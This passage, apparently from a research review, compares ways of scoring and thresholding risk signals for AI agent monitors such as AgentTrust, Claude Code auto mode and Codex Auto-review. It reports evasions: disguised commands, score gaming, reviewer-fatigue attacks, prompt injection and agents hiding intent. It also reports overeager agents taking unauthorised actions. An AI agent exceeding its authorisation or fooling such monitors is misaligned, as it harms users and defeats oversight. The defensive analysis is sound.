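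Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general but allows exceptions, including cases where probabilities are unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a better basis for worst-case reasoning is risk-avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. In a checking layer, this can support penalizing severe harm more heavily while still considering other outcomes, which is a weaker measure than letting the highest score decide alone.

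### Uncovering disguised commands

AgentTrust's normaliser, a check that rewrites shell commands to remove disguises, should only ever raise the risk level. Yang reran both benchmarks without it. On the 630-scenario benchmark, misses rose from 22 to 54 of the 344 dangerous actions (6.4% to 15.7%). On the 300-scenario benchmark, which includes few disguised commands, the results did not change.

Correct verdicts on the larger set fell by 32, and misses rose by the same number. Yang gives no false-alarm rate for this test, but the match suggests that the normaliser adds few or no false alarms. The model judge also reduced misses on this set, but it added false alarms.

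The rewritten versions all describe the same command. If one of them shows that the command deletes everything, the original's harmless appearance is no evidence that it is safe. Averaging across versions would let an attacker lower the score by adding more disguises. A judge's score, by contrast, is a separate assessment that can be too high or too low, and it may be right when a rule is wrong.

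The benefit depends on how often disguises occur. About 95 of the 630 scenarios test them, probably a far larger share than in ordinary work. The normaliser also misses some nested disguises. In one case it decoded only the outer layer of a deletion command, so AgentTrust issued a warning, which would have let the command run.

Rewriting a command sometimes shows that it is harmless. A command that deletes the folder named in a variable may look dangerous until the normaliser fills in the name of a temporary folder. A check that can only raise the risk level can't use this information. This limitation is reasonable for AgentTrust, which works on the text alone and may not have decoded the whole command.

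### Auditing and gaming the score

An auditor can confirm a "high" rating under the maximum rule by finding a single high score. AgentTrust makes this easier by listing the rules, risk patterns and session alerts behind each verdict. Confirming a "low" rating takes more work, because the auditor has to check every score.

Adding low scores can lower an average but not a maximum. Two more dimensions scoring 1 would lower the branch deletion's average from medium to low (1.4), while its maximum would stay at 3. ARC averages only the dimensions that apply to a given type of agent, so if the average decided the tier, a team could lower the average by arguing that another low-scoring dimension applied.

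The maximum rule gives people an incentive to lower the highest score. ARC's decision-support system scores 3 only for data sensitivity. If an assessor agreed to call the data merely confidential, the system would drop from Tier 3 to Tier 2, although its average would fall only from 1.42 to 1.33.

Attackers can also exploit a rule that raises too many alarms. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind harmless ones that tire the reviewer. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it escalated 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. These figures depend on Turan's assumed fatigue curve, so they only illustrate the danger.

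### Where the rule fits

The maximum rule works best with a few precise checks for rare and disastrous actions. Suppose an operator uses three checks, for deleting a production database, sending passwords outside the company, and disabling backups. If each wrongly flags one harmless action in 5,000, they raise at most about six false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions, and one reviewer can examine all of those carefully. Twelve independent checks that each flag 10% of harmless actions would raise about 7,200 false alarms over the same number of actions.

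A very low false-alarm rate is hard to achieve and to prove. AgentTrust's rules flagged harmless actions about ten times as often in new scenarios as in the ones Yang had used to patch the rules. To be 95% confident that a check's false-alarm rate is below one in 5,000, an operator would have to run it on about 15,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

Less precise checks are easier to justify when flags don't need review. ARC's controls apply once to a whole agent, and an automatic refusal takes no reviewing time, though it may block legitimate work. False alarms in these cases still cost money and cause inconvenience, but they don't make reviewers more likely to miss a real threat.

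## How can risk signals be combined and thresholds set instead?

Few checks on agent actions are precise enough to suit the maximum rule. A designer can instead first use all the signals together to estimate how likely an action is to do harm, then decide whether that probability justifies a reviewer's time.

### Five signals about one upload

Suppose an agent proposes to send a folder of error logs to a server outside the company, and five checks each score the action from 0 to 1.

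| Check | Score |
|---|---|
| Destination (how unfamiliar the server is) | 0.6 |
| Command pattern (how much it resembles data theft) | 0.5 |
| Model judge | 0.4 |
| Data sensitivity | 0.1 |
| Session history | 0.1 |

The server is the company's new log-collection service. The first three scores are all high because nobody has used the server before. Five ways of combining the scores give very different results.

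| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.60 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.34 |
| Weighted sum with hard overrides | 0.34 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.90 |
| Model fitted to outcomes | 0.01 |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅

With five weights of 0.2, the upload's average score is 0.34. Averaging lets low scores offset a high one, and here it also counts the unfamiliar server three times. If the designer added two more checks that react to the server's name and score 0.6 each, the average would rise to 0.41 without any new evidence.

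*Hard overrides* limit the first problem. The designer lists a few conditions, such as a password in the files, that escalate an action regardless of its total score. The upload meets none of them, so its score stays at 0.34. Overrides protect only against the harms on the list, and each override adds false alarms, so the method moves back toward the maximum rule as the list grows. The single-reading trigger in the 2012 early warning score was a hard override.

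*Noisy-OR* treats each score as the probability that one particular risk would cause harm by itself. If the risks are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s₅)

For the upload, this is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.90. Unlike the maximum, the formula lets several modest warnings add up to a serious one. But its result is never lower than the highest score, so at the same threshold it escalates everything the maximum rule does and more. It also double-counts badly, since counting the unfamiliar server only once would lower the result to 0.68. Even that figure is meaningless unless 0.6 is a real probability, and it is implausible that six in ten uploads to new servers are theft.

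A *fitted model* learns its weights from past actions whose outcomes are known. The most common kind, logistic regression, uses

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁s₁ + … + b₅s₅

Suppose the company's records give a starting value b₀ of −7 and weights of 1.5, 0.5, 2, 3 and 2, in the order of the table. Then z is −4.55, and the upload has a 1.0% chance of being harmful. That is about eleven times the 0.09% chance for an action that scores zero on every check, but 99 in 100 such uploads would still be harmless. Fitting reduces double-counting by giving the command pattern a small weight, because the pattern adds little once the destination is known.

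Getting enough outcomes to fit the weights is difficult. An old rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten harmful examples per weight. Five weights would need 50 harmful examples, which means recording about 50,000 actions if one in 1,000 is harmful. The records also lack outcomes for the actions that reviewers rejected, which include many of the most suspicious. A fitted model also doesn't reflect attacks that began after the records ended.

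### Is a 1% score really 1%?

Testers usually check calibration by sorting past actions into bands by score, then comparing each band's average score with the share of its actions that proved harmful.

When harm is rare, even a large band of similarly scored actions contains few harmful ones. If 1,000 actions scored about 1% and 10 of them proved harmful, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. An operator would need about 38,000 actions in that band alone to measure the rate to within a tenth of its value. Labelling every high-scoring action and a random tenth of the rest saves work, but each harmful action in the random tenth then counts as ten, so the estimate of missed harmful actions stays rough.

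A single-number summary such as the Brier score can look good even when a model can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the outcome, where harmful counts as 1 and harmless as 0, so lower is better. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a model that gives every action a 0.1% probability of harm gets a near-perfect Brier score of about 0.001. The model is also perfectly calibrated, yet it gives a database deletion the same probability as a spelling correction. A tester therefore has to check separately whether harmful actions get higher scores than harmless ones.

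The probabilities from a model trained on a benchmark need a further correction, because harmful actions are much more common in benchmarks than in real traffic. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and the model gives an action a 90% probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one action in 1,000 is harmful, the odds are about 1,000 times lower, so the probability is about 0.9%. This correction is valid only if harmful actions look the same in the benchmark as in real traffic, and harmless actions do too.

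When reviewers disagree about which actions are unsafe, calibration depends on whose labels are used. Of Turan's three model reviewers, the cautious one labeled about twice as many actions unsafe as the pragmatic one, so a score calibrated to one set of labels would be off by a factor of about two on the other. Their majority label matched Turan's own only 74% of the time. An operator can reduce such disputes by predicting checkable events, such as whether anyone later had to restore a deleted file. Where that isn't possible, the model can predict what share of reviewers would object.

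### When is a review worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the loss if it runs, c the chance that a reviewer stops it, and r the cost of a review. Escalating the action prevents an expected loss of p × c × H, so it is worthwhile when

p × c × H > r, or equivalently p > r ÷ (c × H)

Suppose a leak of the error logs would cost $1,000 and a review takes two minutes at $1 a minute. If reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they see, a review is worth its cost when the probability of a leak is above 0.22%. The upload has a 1% probability of causing a leak, so it should go to a reviewer, who prevents an expected loss of $9 for $2.

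If reviewers stop only 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold rises to 1.5% and the upload should run without review. The upload is just as risky as before, but review would prevent too little harm to be worthwhile. Lowering the threshold to compensate for careless reviewing would therefore add very little protection.

Reviewers also sometimes reject harmless actions. If they do so with probability w, and each wrong rejection causes a loss of D, the benefit of review must also cover an expected loss of (1 − p) × w × D. Since almost all actions are harmless, this term can matter even when w is small.

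The costs in the formula need as much scrutiny as the probabilities. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) discusses fraud models trained to avoid missed fraud without a reviewed limit on wrongly declined customers. Such a model can decline one group more often than others, even without data on group membership. Using a single average cost per false alarm would hide that disparity.

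### Keeping costs out of the probability

Costs should change the threshold but not the probability. If a developer decides that a leak would do ten times as much damage as first thought, the upload is still 1% likely to be harmful. Including the costs in a model judge's prompt may affect its probability estimate.

Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this with four AI code reviewers. The reviewers assessed 720 patches (proposed code changes), half of which had failed an automated test. In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one were equally costly. In the other, accepting a bad patch cost ten times as much. The best decision is to reject a patch when

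p ≥ cost of rejecting a good patch ÷ (cost of accepting a bad patch + cost of rejecting a good patch)

This gives a threshold of 50% when the costs are equal and 9.1% when their ratio is ten to one. Both prompts stated the threshold and used the same patch and evidence.

The reviewers' failure probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of this was noise, since the answers also changed when the same prompt was repeated. Beyond that noise, the costs moved the probabilities by 2.0 to 6.8 points, though for one of the four reviewers this could be chance. Three reviewers gave lower failure probabilities on average when a mistake had a higher cost, which made them more likely to accept bad patches. Mistral's model often repeated the threshold as its estimate.

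The effect on decisions was large. The next table shows the average loss per pair of one good and one bad patch, when accepting a bad patch loses ten times as much as rejecting a good one. Rejecting every patch would lose 1 per pair.

| Reviewer | Its own decisions | Same threshold applied to its equal-cost probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 1.01 |
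| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 1.08 |

The improvement in the last column comes mostly from accepting almost nothing, so it doesn't show that the reviewers had become useful.

Kudum and colleagues then built a system that separates the steps. A reviewer estimates the risk without seeing any costs, and a second model, the monitor, gives its own estimate. A logistic regression combines the two estimates, and ordinary code applies the threshold. With equal costs, this system accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost between 0.69 and 0.85 per pair. With a cost ratio of ten to one, it rejected every patch.

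The second opinion added little. For three of the four reviewers, the monitor alone had a better Brier score than the combination. For GPT-5.5, combining improved the score from 0.2216 to 0.2199, which could be due to chance. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25 on this balanced set, so none of these estimates was strong. Separating probability from consequences prevents one kind of error, but no threshold can make up for signals that barely distinguish good actions from bad ones.

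### OpenAI's trade for its code reviewer

OpenAI applied similar reasoning to an automated reviewer that comments on code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want the reviewer to raise findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage to the developer's concentration and trust. The comment is worth making if it is at least 37.5% likely to be correct. A comment about a typing error in a private notebook might be 95% likely to be correct but save only two minutes, so it isn't worth making.

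The team accepted "modestly reduced recall", meaning that the reviewer catches a somewhat smaller share of real bugs, in return for fewer false alarms. They argue that developers bypass a slow or noisy tool. They also improved both recall and the false alarm rate by letting the reviewer read the whole code repository and run the code, instead of showing it only the changed lines.

When the reviewer comments on a proposed change, authors change their code 52.7% of the time, and over 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. These figures suggest that developers value the tool, but they don't measure the bugs it no longer reports, and an author may change code in response to a wrong comment. Trębacz and colleagues don't publish the costs they used or how much recall they gave up.

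The choice also suits code review better than some agent actions. A bug the reviewer misses may still turn up in testing, whereas a wiped database has no later check. OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it uses automated checks to train models. Those checks can be oversensitive because no person has to read their output.

### Choosing what to review when time runs short

The cost formula treats each action separately, so it can result in more reviews than anyone has time for. The table shows its results for five actions that are waiting at the same time. Reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions, but only 10% for the software package, because they usually can't tell from the prompt whether it is malicious.

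| Action | Probability of harm | Loss | Minutes to review | Expected loss prevented | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of a year's measurements | 2% | $500,000 | 10 | $9,000 | $900 |
| Refund a customer, possibly for the second time | 30% | $40 | 1 | $10.80 | $10.80 |
| Upload the error logs | 1% | $1,000 | 2 | $9 | $4.50 |
| Install an unknown software package | 5% | $2,000 | 4 | $10 | $2.50 |
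| Delete thirty old branches | 2% | $500 | 5 | $9 | $1.80 |

If review costs $1 a minute, all five actions are worth reviewing, which would take 22 minutes. If the reviewer has only 13 minutes, reviewing the actions in order of the last column covers the first three. A queue ordered by probability would start with the refund and the package, leaving eight minutes, too few for the measurements.

An operator can get the same result by raising the price of reviewer time. At $4 a minute, only the first three actions justify a review. With a price, the system can decide on each action as it arrives, while choosing the best n requires it to collect a batch first. But a fixed price doesn't guarantee that reviewers can finish the work on a busy day. Choosing the best n guarantees this, but an attacker could push a harmful action out of the top n by submitting others that look more urgent.

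Turan proposes this approach as future work. The system would escalate based on the expected benefit of a review and how much attention reviewers have left. No one has yet measured it on agent actions, but two methods are close to it. Both come from research on "learning to defer", in which a model decides which cases to hand to people.

### Reviewers with limits

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called DeCCaF. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraud. Another estimates how likely each human expert is to judge that case correctly, and it can learn this even if only one expert has seen each past case. A solver then distributes a whole batch of cases to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Training gives extra weight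 to cases where mistakes are more costly.

When reviewers can take only a limited number of cases, it can be better to give a case to the less accurate reviewer. Suppose reviewer A judges 95% of payments and 90% of code changes correctly, and reviewer B judges 60% and 85% correctly. A is better at both, but if there is one of each to review and each reviewer can take one case, A should take the payment and B the code change. That gives 1.80 correct decisions on average, compared with 1.50 if they swap.

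Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank-account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. The analysts' accuracy depended on the case but not on how many cases they had already seen, so the method keeps analysts within a workload limit without modelling how their accuracy might change as they approach it. The analysts also saw only applications that an earlier model had flagged, so better assignment couldn't recover the fraud that model had missed.

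FALCON, the method for which Zhang and colleagues simulated tiring experts, tracks how many cases the person has handled, and each deferral lowers the person's accuracy on later cases. During training, a penalty grows whenever the system defers more or less often than its budget specifies. The system learns to reserve the person for cases where the AI is likely to be wrong, and to rely on the AI more as the person tires.

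On four sets of images, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over every possible division of work between person and AI, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. In a separate comparison on one of these sets, it led by 2.5 points when the simulated experts did not tire and by more than 4 points when they did. FALCON also did best when Zhang and colleagues used a fatigue curve from real readers of mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

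These tests still simulated all the human decisions. They assumed that every case tired the expert equally, however hard it was, and that experts didn't recover during a session. FALCON also counts every mistake the same. If one agent action in 1,000 were harmful, a system could score 99.9% by letting every action run, so FALCON would need to give different mistakes different weights, as DeCCaF does, before anyone could use it for agent actions.

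### What conformal risk control guarantees

An operator may prefer to set a target miss rate and accept however many escalations result. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose a threshold that keeps an average error below a chosen limit, without assuming that the scores are calibrated.

For agent actions, the operator would collect n actions known to be harmful and score them. The method then picks the highest threshold at which

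(number missed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted miss rate. With 100 harmful examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may miss four. With fewer than 19 examples, no threshold qualifies and the system has to escalate everything. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 examples.

The general version replaces misses with any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to mark tumours in medical images with a limit of 10% on missed tumour area. The missed area averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across splits, so many splits were above 10%.

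The guarantee thus covers the average over many repetitions, in which both the examples used to set the threshold and the new case vary (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). But an operator sets the threshold only once. With 100 examples and four permitted misses, there is a 44% chance the true miss rate is above 5% and a 9% chance it is above 8%.

The method also requires future harmful actions to look as if they came from the same pool as the examples, and attackers have reason to break this condition. For example, a threshold set on AgentTrust's first benchmarks would not have protected against the jump in misses on the later scenarios. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the examples when the difference between them and future actions is known, but an operator rarely knows how the next attack will differ. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms.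 If the scores are poor, meeting the limit on misses may mean escalating nearly everything.

Lowering the threshold never reduces the share of harmful actions that the system flags, so the method can control that share. But the extra escalations may tire reviewers and let more harmful actions through overall, so the method can't control the share that gets past both the system and its reviewers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method may fail completely if more caution can increase the loss.

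According to *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the guarantee of conformal risk control depends on stability, meaning that adding or removing one example must not make the chosen threshold perform much worse. Stability is ensured if the loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious, but must be proved separately for other losses.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two ways to handle losses that can rise as the threshold gets stricter. One replaces the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, which keeps the guarantee but can be very pessimistic. The other does the same to the average loss, which is less pessimistic but gives a guarantee only as the number of examples approaches infinity. Neither would help much with tired reviewers. In Turan's simulation, escalating everything, the strictest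 setting, was worse than the best threshold, so both methods would treat every threshold as at least as bad as escalating everything.

### Published scores that avoid a pure maximum

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), a framework for scoring agent actions, uses a weighted sum. It scores an action on each dimension in each relevant context, multiplies the scores by weights, and rescales the total to run from 0 to 100. In its sample thresholds, actions scoring below 30 run automatically, those from 30 to 60 get safeguards that depend on the type of risk, and those above 60 go to a person.

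In the paper's example, an agent is about to submit a sign-up form on an untrusted website. The action scores 80 on consent, 72 on autonomy and 55 on reversibility, and its overall score is 58. The agent therefore pauses to confirm the user's email address and identity. Under a maximum rule with the same thresholds, the overall score would have been 80 and the agent would have escalated.

AURA also measures how unevenly risk is spread across dimensions. If an action scores 100 on one of five equally weighted dimensions and 0 on the rest, its total is only 20, but its concentration is 80 out of 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outlying score in such cases. But their sample thresholds don't account for concentration, so a designer who copied only those would let the action run.

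For financial institutions, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score that blends impact with autonomy:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the potential harm, scored from 1 to 10, A is the agent's autonomy, scored from 1 to 5, and T measures the agent's tools, with more weight for those that make irreversible changes. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top tier, and those that score below 15.2 are in the lowest.

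T can't exceed 20, so tools add at most 8 points and can't move an agent out of the lowest tier by themselves. In one example, an agent that indexes documents has 60 read-only tools but little impact or autonomy. It scores 9.2, whereas adding up its tools would have put it near the top.

Because the score multiplies impact by autonomy, an agent with an impact of 9 gets at most 13.4, which is in the lowest tier, if a human must approve its every action. Such a low score is justified only if approval works, and the evidence on people who approve agent actions gives little support for that. Narayanan and Nagaraj also keep a worst-case rule for agents that depend on one another. If one agent fails validation, the system blocks every agent that uses its output, directly or indirectly.

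| Source | What it rates | Method | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satta Chiris and Mishra | Single actions | Weighted sum, plus a measure of concentration | One illustrative case |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Whole agents | Blend of impact, autonomy and tools | Simulated inventory of 17 agents |
| Kudum and colleagues | Code patches | Fitted model | Recorded test results for 400 patches |

Only the fitted model in the last row was checked against real outcomes, and those were failed software tests, not harm. Neither of the other two schemes comes with evidence that the actions or agents it scores highly do more damage. Their weights and thresholds are judgements, as is ARC's use of the maximum.

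### Keeping the scores apart

A designer can also decline to combine the scores, as the US standard for national security systems, CNSSI 1253, does with its three ratings.

For an agent's action, each dimension of risk would have its own threshold and response. A high score for data sensitivity could go to the person responsible for the data, and a high score for irreversibility to someone who knows whether a backup exists. Each reviewer would get fewer requests and have a specific question to answer. The designer would not have to decide how much privacy is worth how much reversibility, but would still have to calibrate each threshold separately and weigh its false alarms against its misses.

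Keeping a separate rating for each dimension of risk helps only if the ratings lead to different responses. CNSSI 1253 can keep three ratings because each one selects different security controls. If a high score on any dimension sends an action to the same reviewer, the system escalates exactly the actions that the maximum rule would.

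## What can a flagged action trigger other than a human review?

A flag can start a second automatic check, send the action back to the agent with a refusal, or limit the damage the action can do. In most of the earlier examples, every false alarm took up a person's time. With these responses, a sensitive first check takes up much less of that time, although none of them catches every problem.

### A second check that can clear a flag

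Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions in the user's place, checks suspicious actions twice. A fast filter first reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Actions that pass run at once. If the filter flags an action, the classifier rereads the same material, reasons step by step, and either confirms the block or clears the action.

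Anthropic tested the filter alone and the two stages together on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The last three rows of the table apply the results from the first two sets to the earlier example of 10,000 everyday actions, 10 of them harmful.

| | Fast filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
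|---|---|---|
| False alarms, real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| False alarms in 10,000 everyday actions | 849 | 40 |
| Harmful actions caught, of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Precision | 1% | 17% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both the filter and the reasoning stage object, so the reasoning stage can clear the filter's false alarms. It clears about 95% of them. Under the maximum rule, the false-alarm rate could not have fallen below the filter's 8.5%.

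The reasoning stage also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. In the everyday example, the system lets through one of these actions for about every 780 false alarms it avoids.

Sending the filter's flags to human reviewers instead would work poorly. They would get about 860 flags a day, which would take 29 hours to review at two minutes each. To stop as many harmful actions as the reasoning stage does, they would also have to reject 89% of the harmful actions the filter flags, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6%.

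The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

### Why the reasoning stage loses catches

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code, but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, the user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning overwriting the project's history, or might have approved one similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

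The classifier judges consent without seeing the agent's own explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes them because an agent could argue for a bad action, and a web page it had read could contain hostile instructions. Including the explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at handling overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without tool output, if an agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

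Some extra information does help a classifier catch attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

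### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. An action that would go outside the sandbox, such as using the network, needs approval. Auto-review has a separate agent decide whether to approve it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue for a separate reviewer because an agent trained to finish the user's task may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle.

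They illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 actions went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the 7 denials, the agent continued by a safer route. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, users would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3. The sandbox contributes the most in absolute terms because it removes the need for a decision on 93% of actions. The reviewer handles nearly all of the rest.

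The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. Auto-review denied 90.3% of a separate set of synthetic overeager actions. If it did equally well in the snapshot, its seven denials would imply at most about eight harmful requests among the 720, with fewer than one approved by mistake. But real harmful requests may be harder to recognise than synthetic ones. The reviewer's 99.1% approval rate on real requests doesn't rule out mistaken approvals either. Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests that users had approved, so it shows agreement with users, who may have approved some harmful actions.

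Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test Auto-review and auto mode against prompt injection, in which content that the agent reads contains hostile instructions. The test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 of the 720 attacks succeeded without checks and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds. OpenAI also updated Auto-review soon after the test.

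Trębacz and colleagues state that the reviewer offers no guarantee and that testers found ways to mislead it. The reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and an agent that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look ordinary.

### Asking for a second opinion only in doubtful cases

A second check can also focus on actions that are hard for the first to classify. Yang tried this in a pilot on AgentTrust's 300-scenario benchmark, consulting the model judge only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". The pilot kept about 80% of the reduction in misses, with about 30% of the added false alarms. Applying those proportions to the published rates gives about 1.7% misses and 4.3% false alarms, compared with 0.8% and 9.0% when the judge checks everything the rules haven't blocked.

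The false-alarm figure is hard to reconcile with Yang's definition, which counts a harmless action as a false alarm once the rules mark it "warn" or "review", before the judge sees it. The judge never sees actions that the rules allow, so the pilot should have added no false alarms. Yang may have counted harmless actions that the judge raised from a warning to a block, but the paper gives no counts.

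Under the pilot's design, the judge also can't catch a dangerous action that the rules classify as safe. This matters most for unfamiliar actions, which AgentTrust allows by default.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* tested a similar method on ordinary task errors. A small model proposed each step, and a program sent a stronger model the steps most likely to fail. The program sent 31% of steps, and wrong actions in the riskier tiers fell from 8 to 2 out of 52. Sending about a third of steps at random left about six wrong actions. In a longer test with 100 multi-step tasks, the selective method completed 69 and random selection completed 60, a difference that could be due to chance.

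### When the agent and the checker share a blind spot

A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Incomplete requests are a likely source of shared mistakes, because the agent has to guess what the user meant and the checker has only the same request to judge that guess against.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a system that also runs other people's jobs. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unauthorised by the benchmark's definition. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 run, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Its classifier examined only 160 of the 253 actions, and among these it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Auto mode raised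 the number of tasks completed safely only from 38 to 42 of the 128.

These rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues built the benchmark as a stress test, with permitted and forbidden targets that closely resemble each other. They warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team unconnected with the AgentTrust paper, used the same 128 requests to find out why checkers fail. It tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, which missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the unauthorised actions respectively. The checkers blocked authorised and unauthorised actions at such similar rates that the differences could be due to chance.

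Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's rules allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

It is debatable whether a checker should count as wrong for not applying a rule nobody had stated. By Anthropic's standard it should, because Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

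Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose files or jobs the agent could change and where. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

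Better information therefore reduced both kinds of error, whereas changing a threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. It also changed the agents' behaviour. They proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks with the scope stated. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and users writing their own would leave things out or make mistakes.

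Stronger checking models did not compensate for unclear requests. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer every time it reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

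The samples are small and the results unstable. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of the 24 unauthorised actions in its sample when the agent first proposed them. When the checker judged the same actions twice more, it missed 10 and 16.

Codex's remaining misses also depend partly on how its reviewer combines two ratings, one for how well the user has authorised an action and one for how much harm it could do. With the scope stated, 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions got a low authorisation rating. The reviewer blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible. A worst-case rule that blocked every action with a low authorisation rating would have stopped all 76. The ratings cover only unauthorised actions, so they don't show how many legitimate actions such a rule would have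 blocked.

### Refusing the action

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer approach. This suits tasks that the agent can complete in more than one way, because a false alarm then usually leads to another attempt instead of an interruption. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

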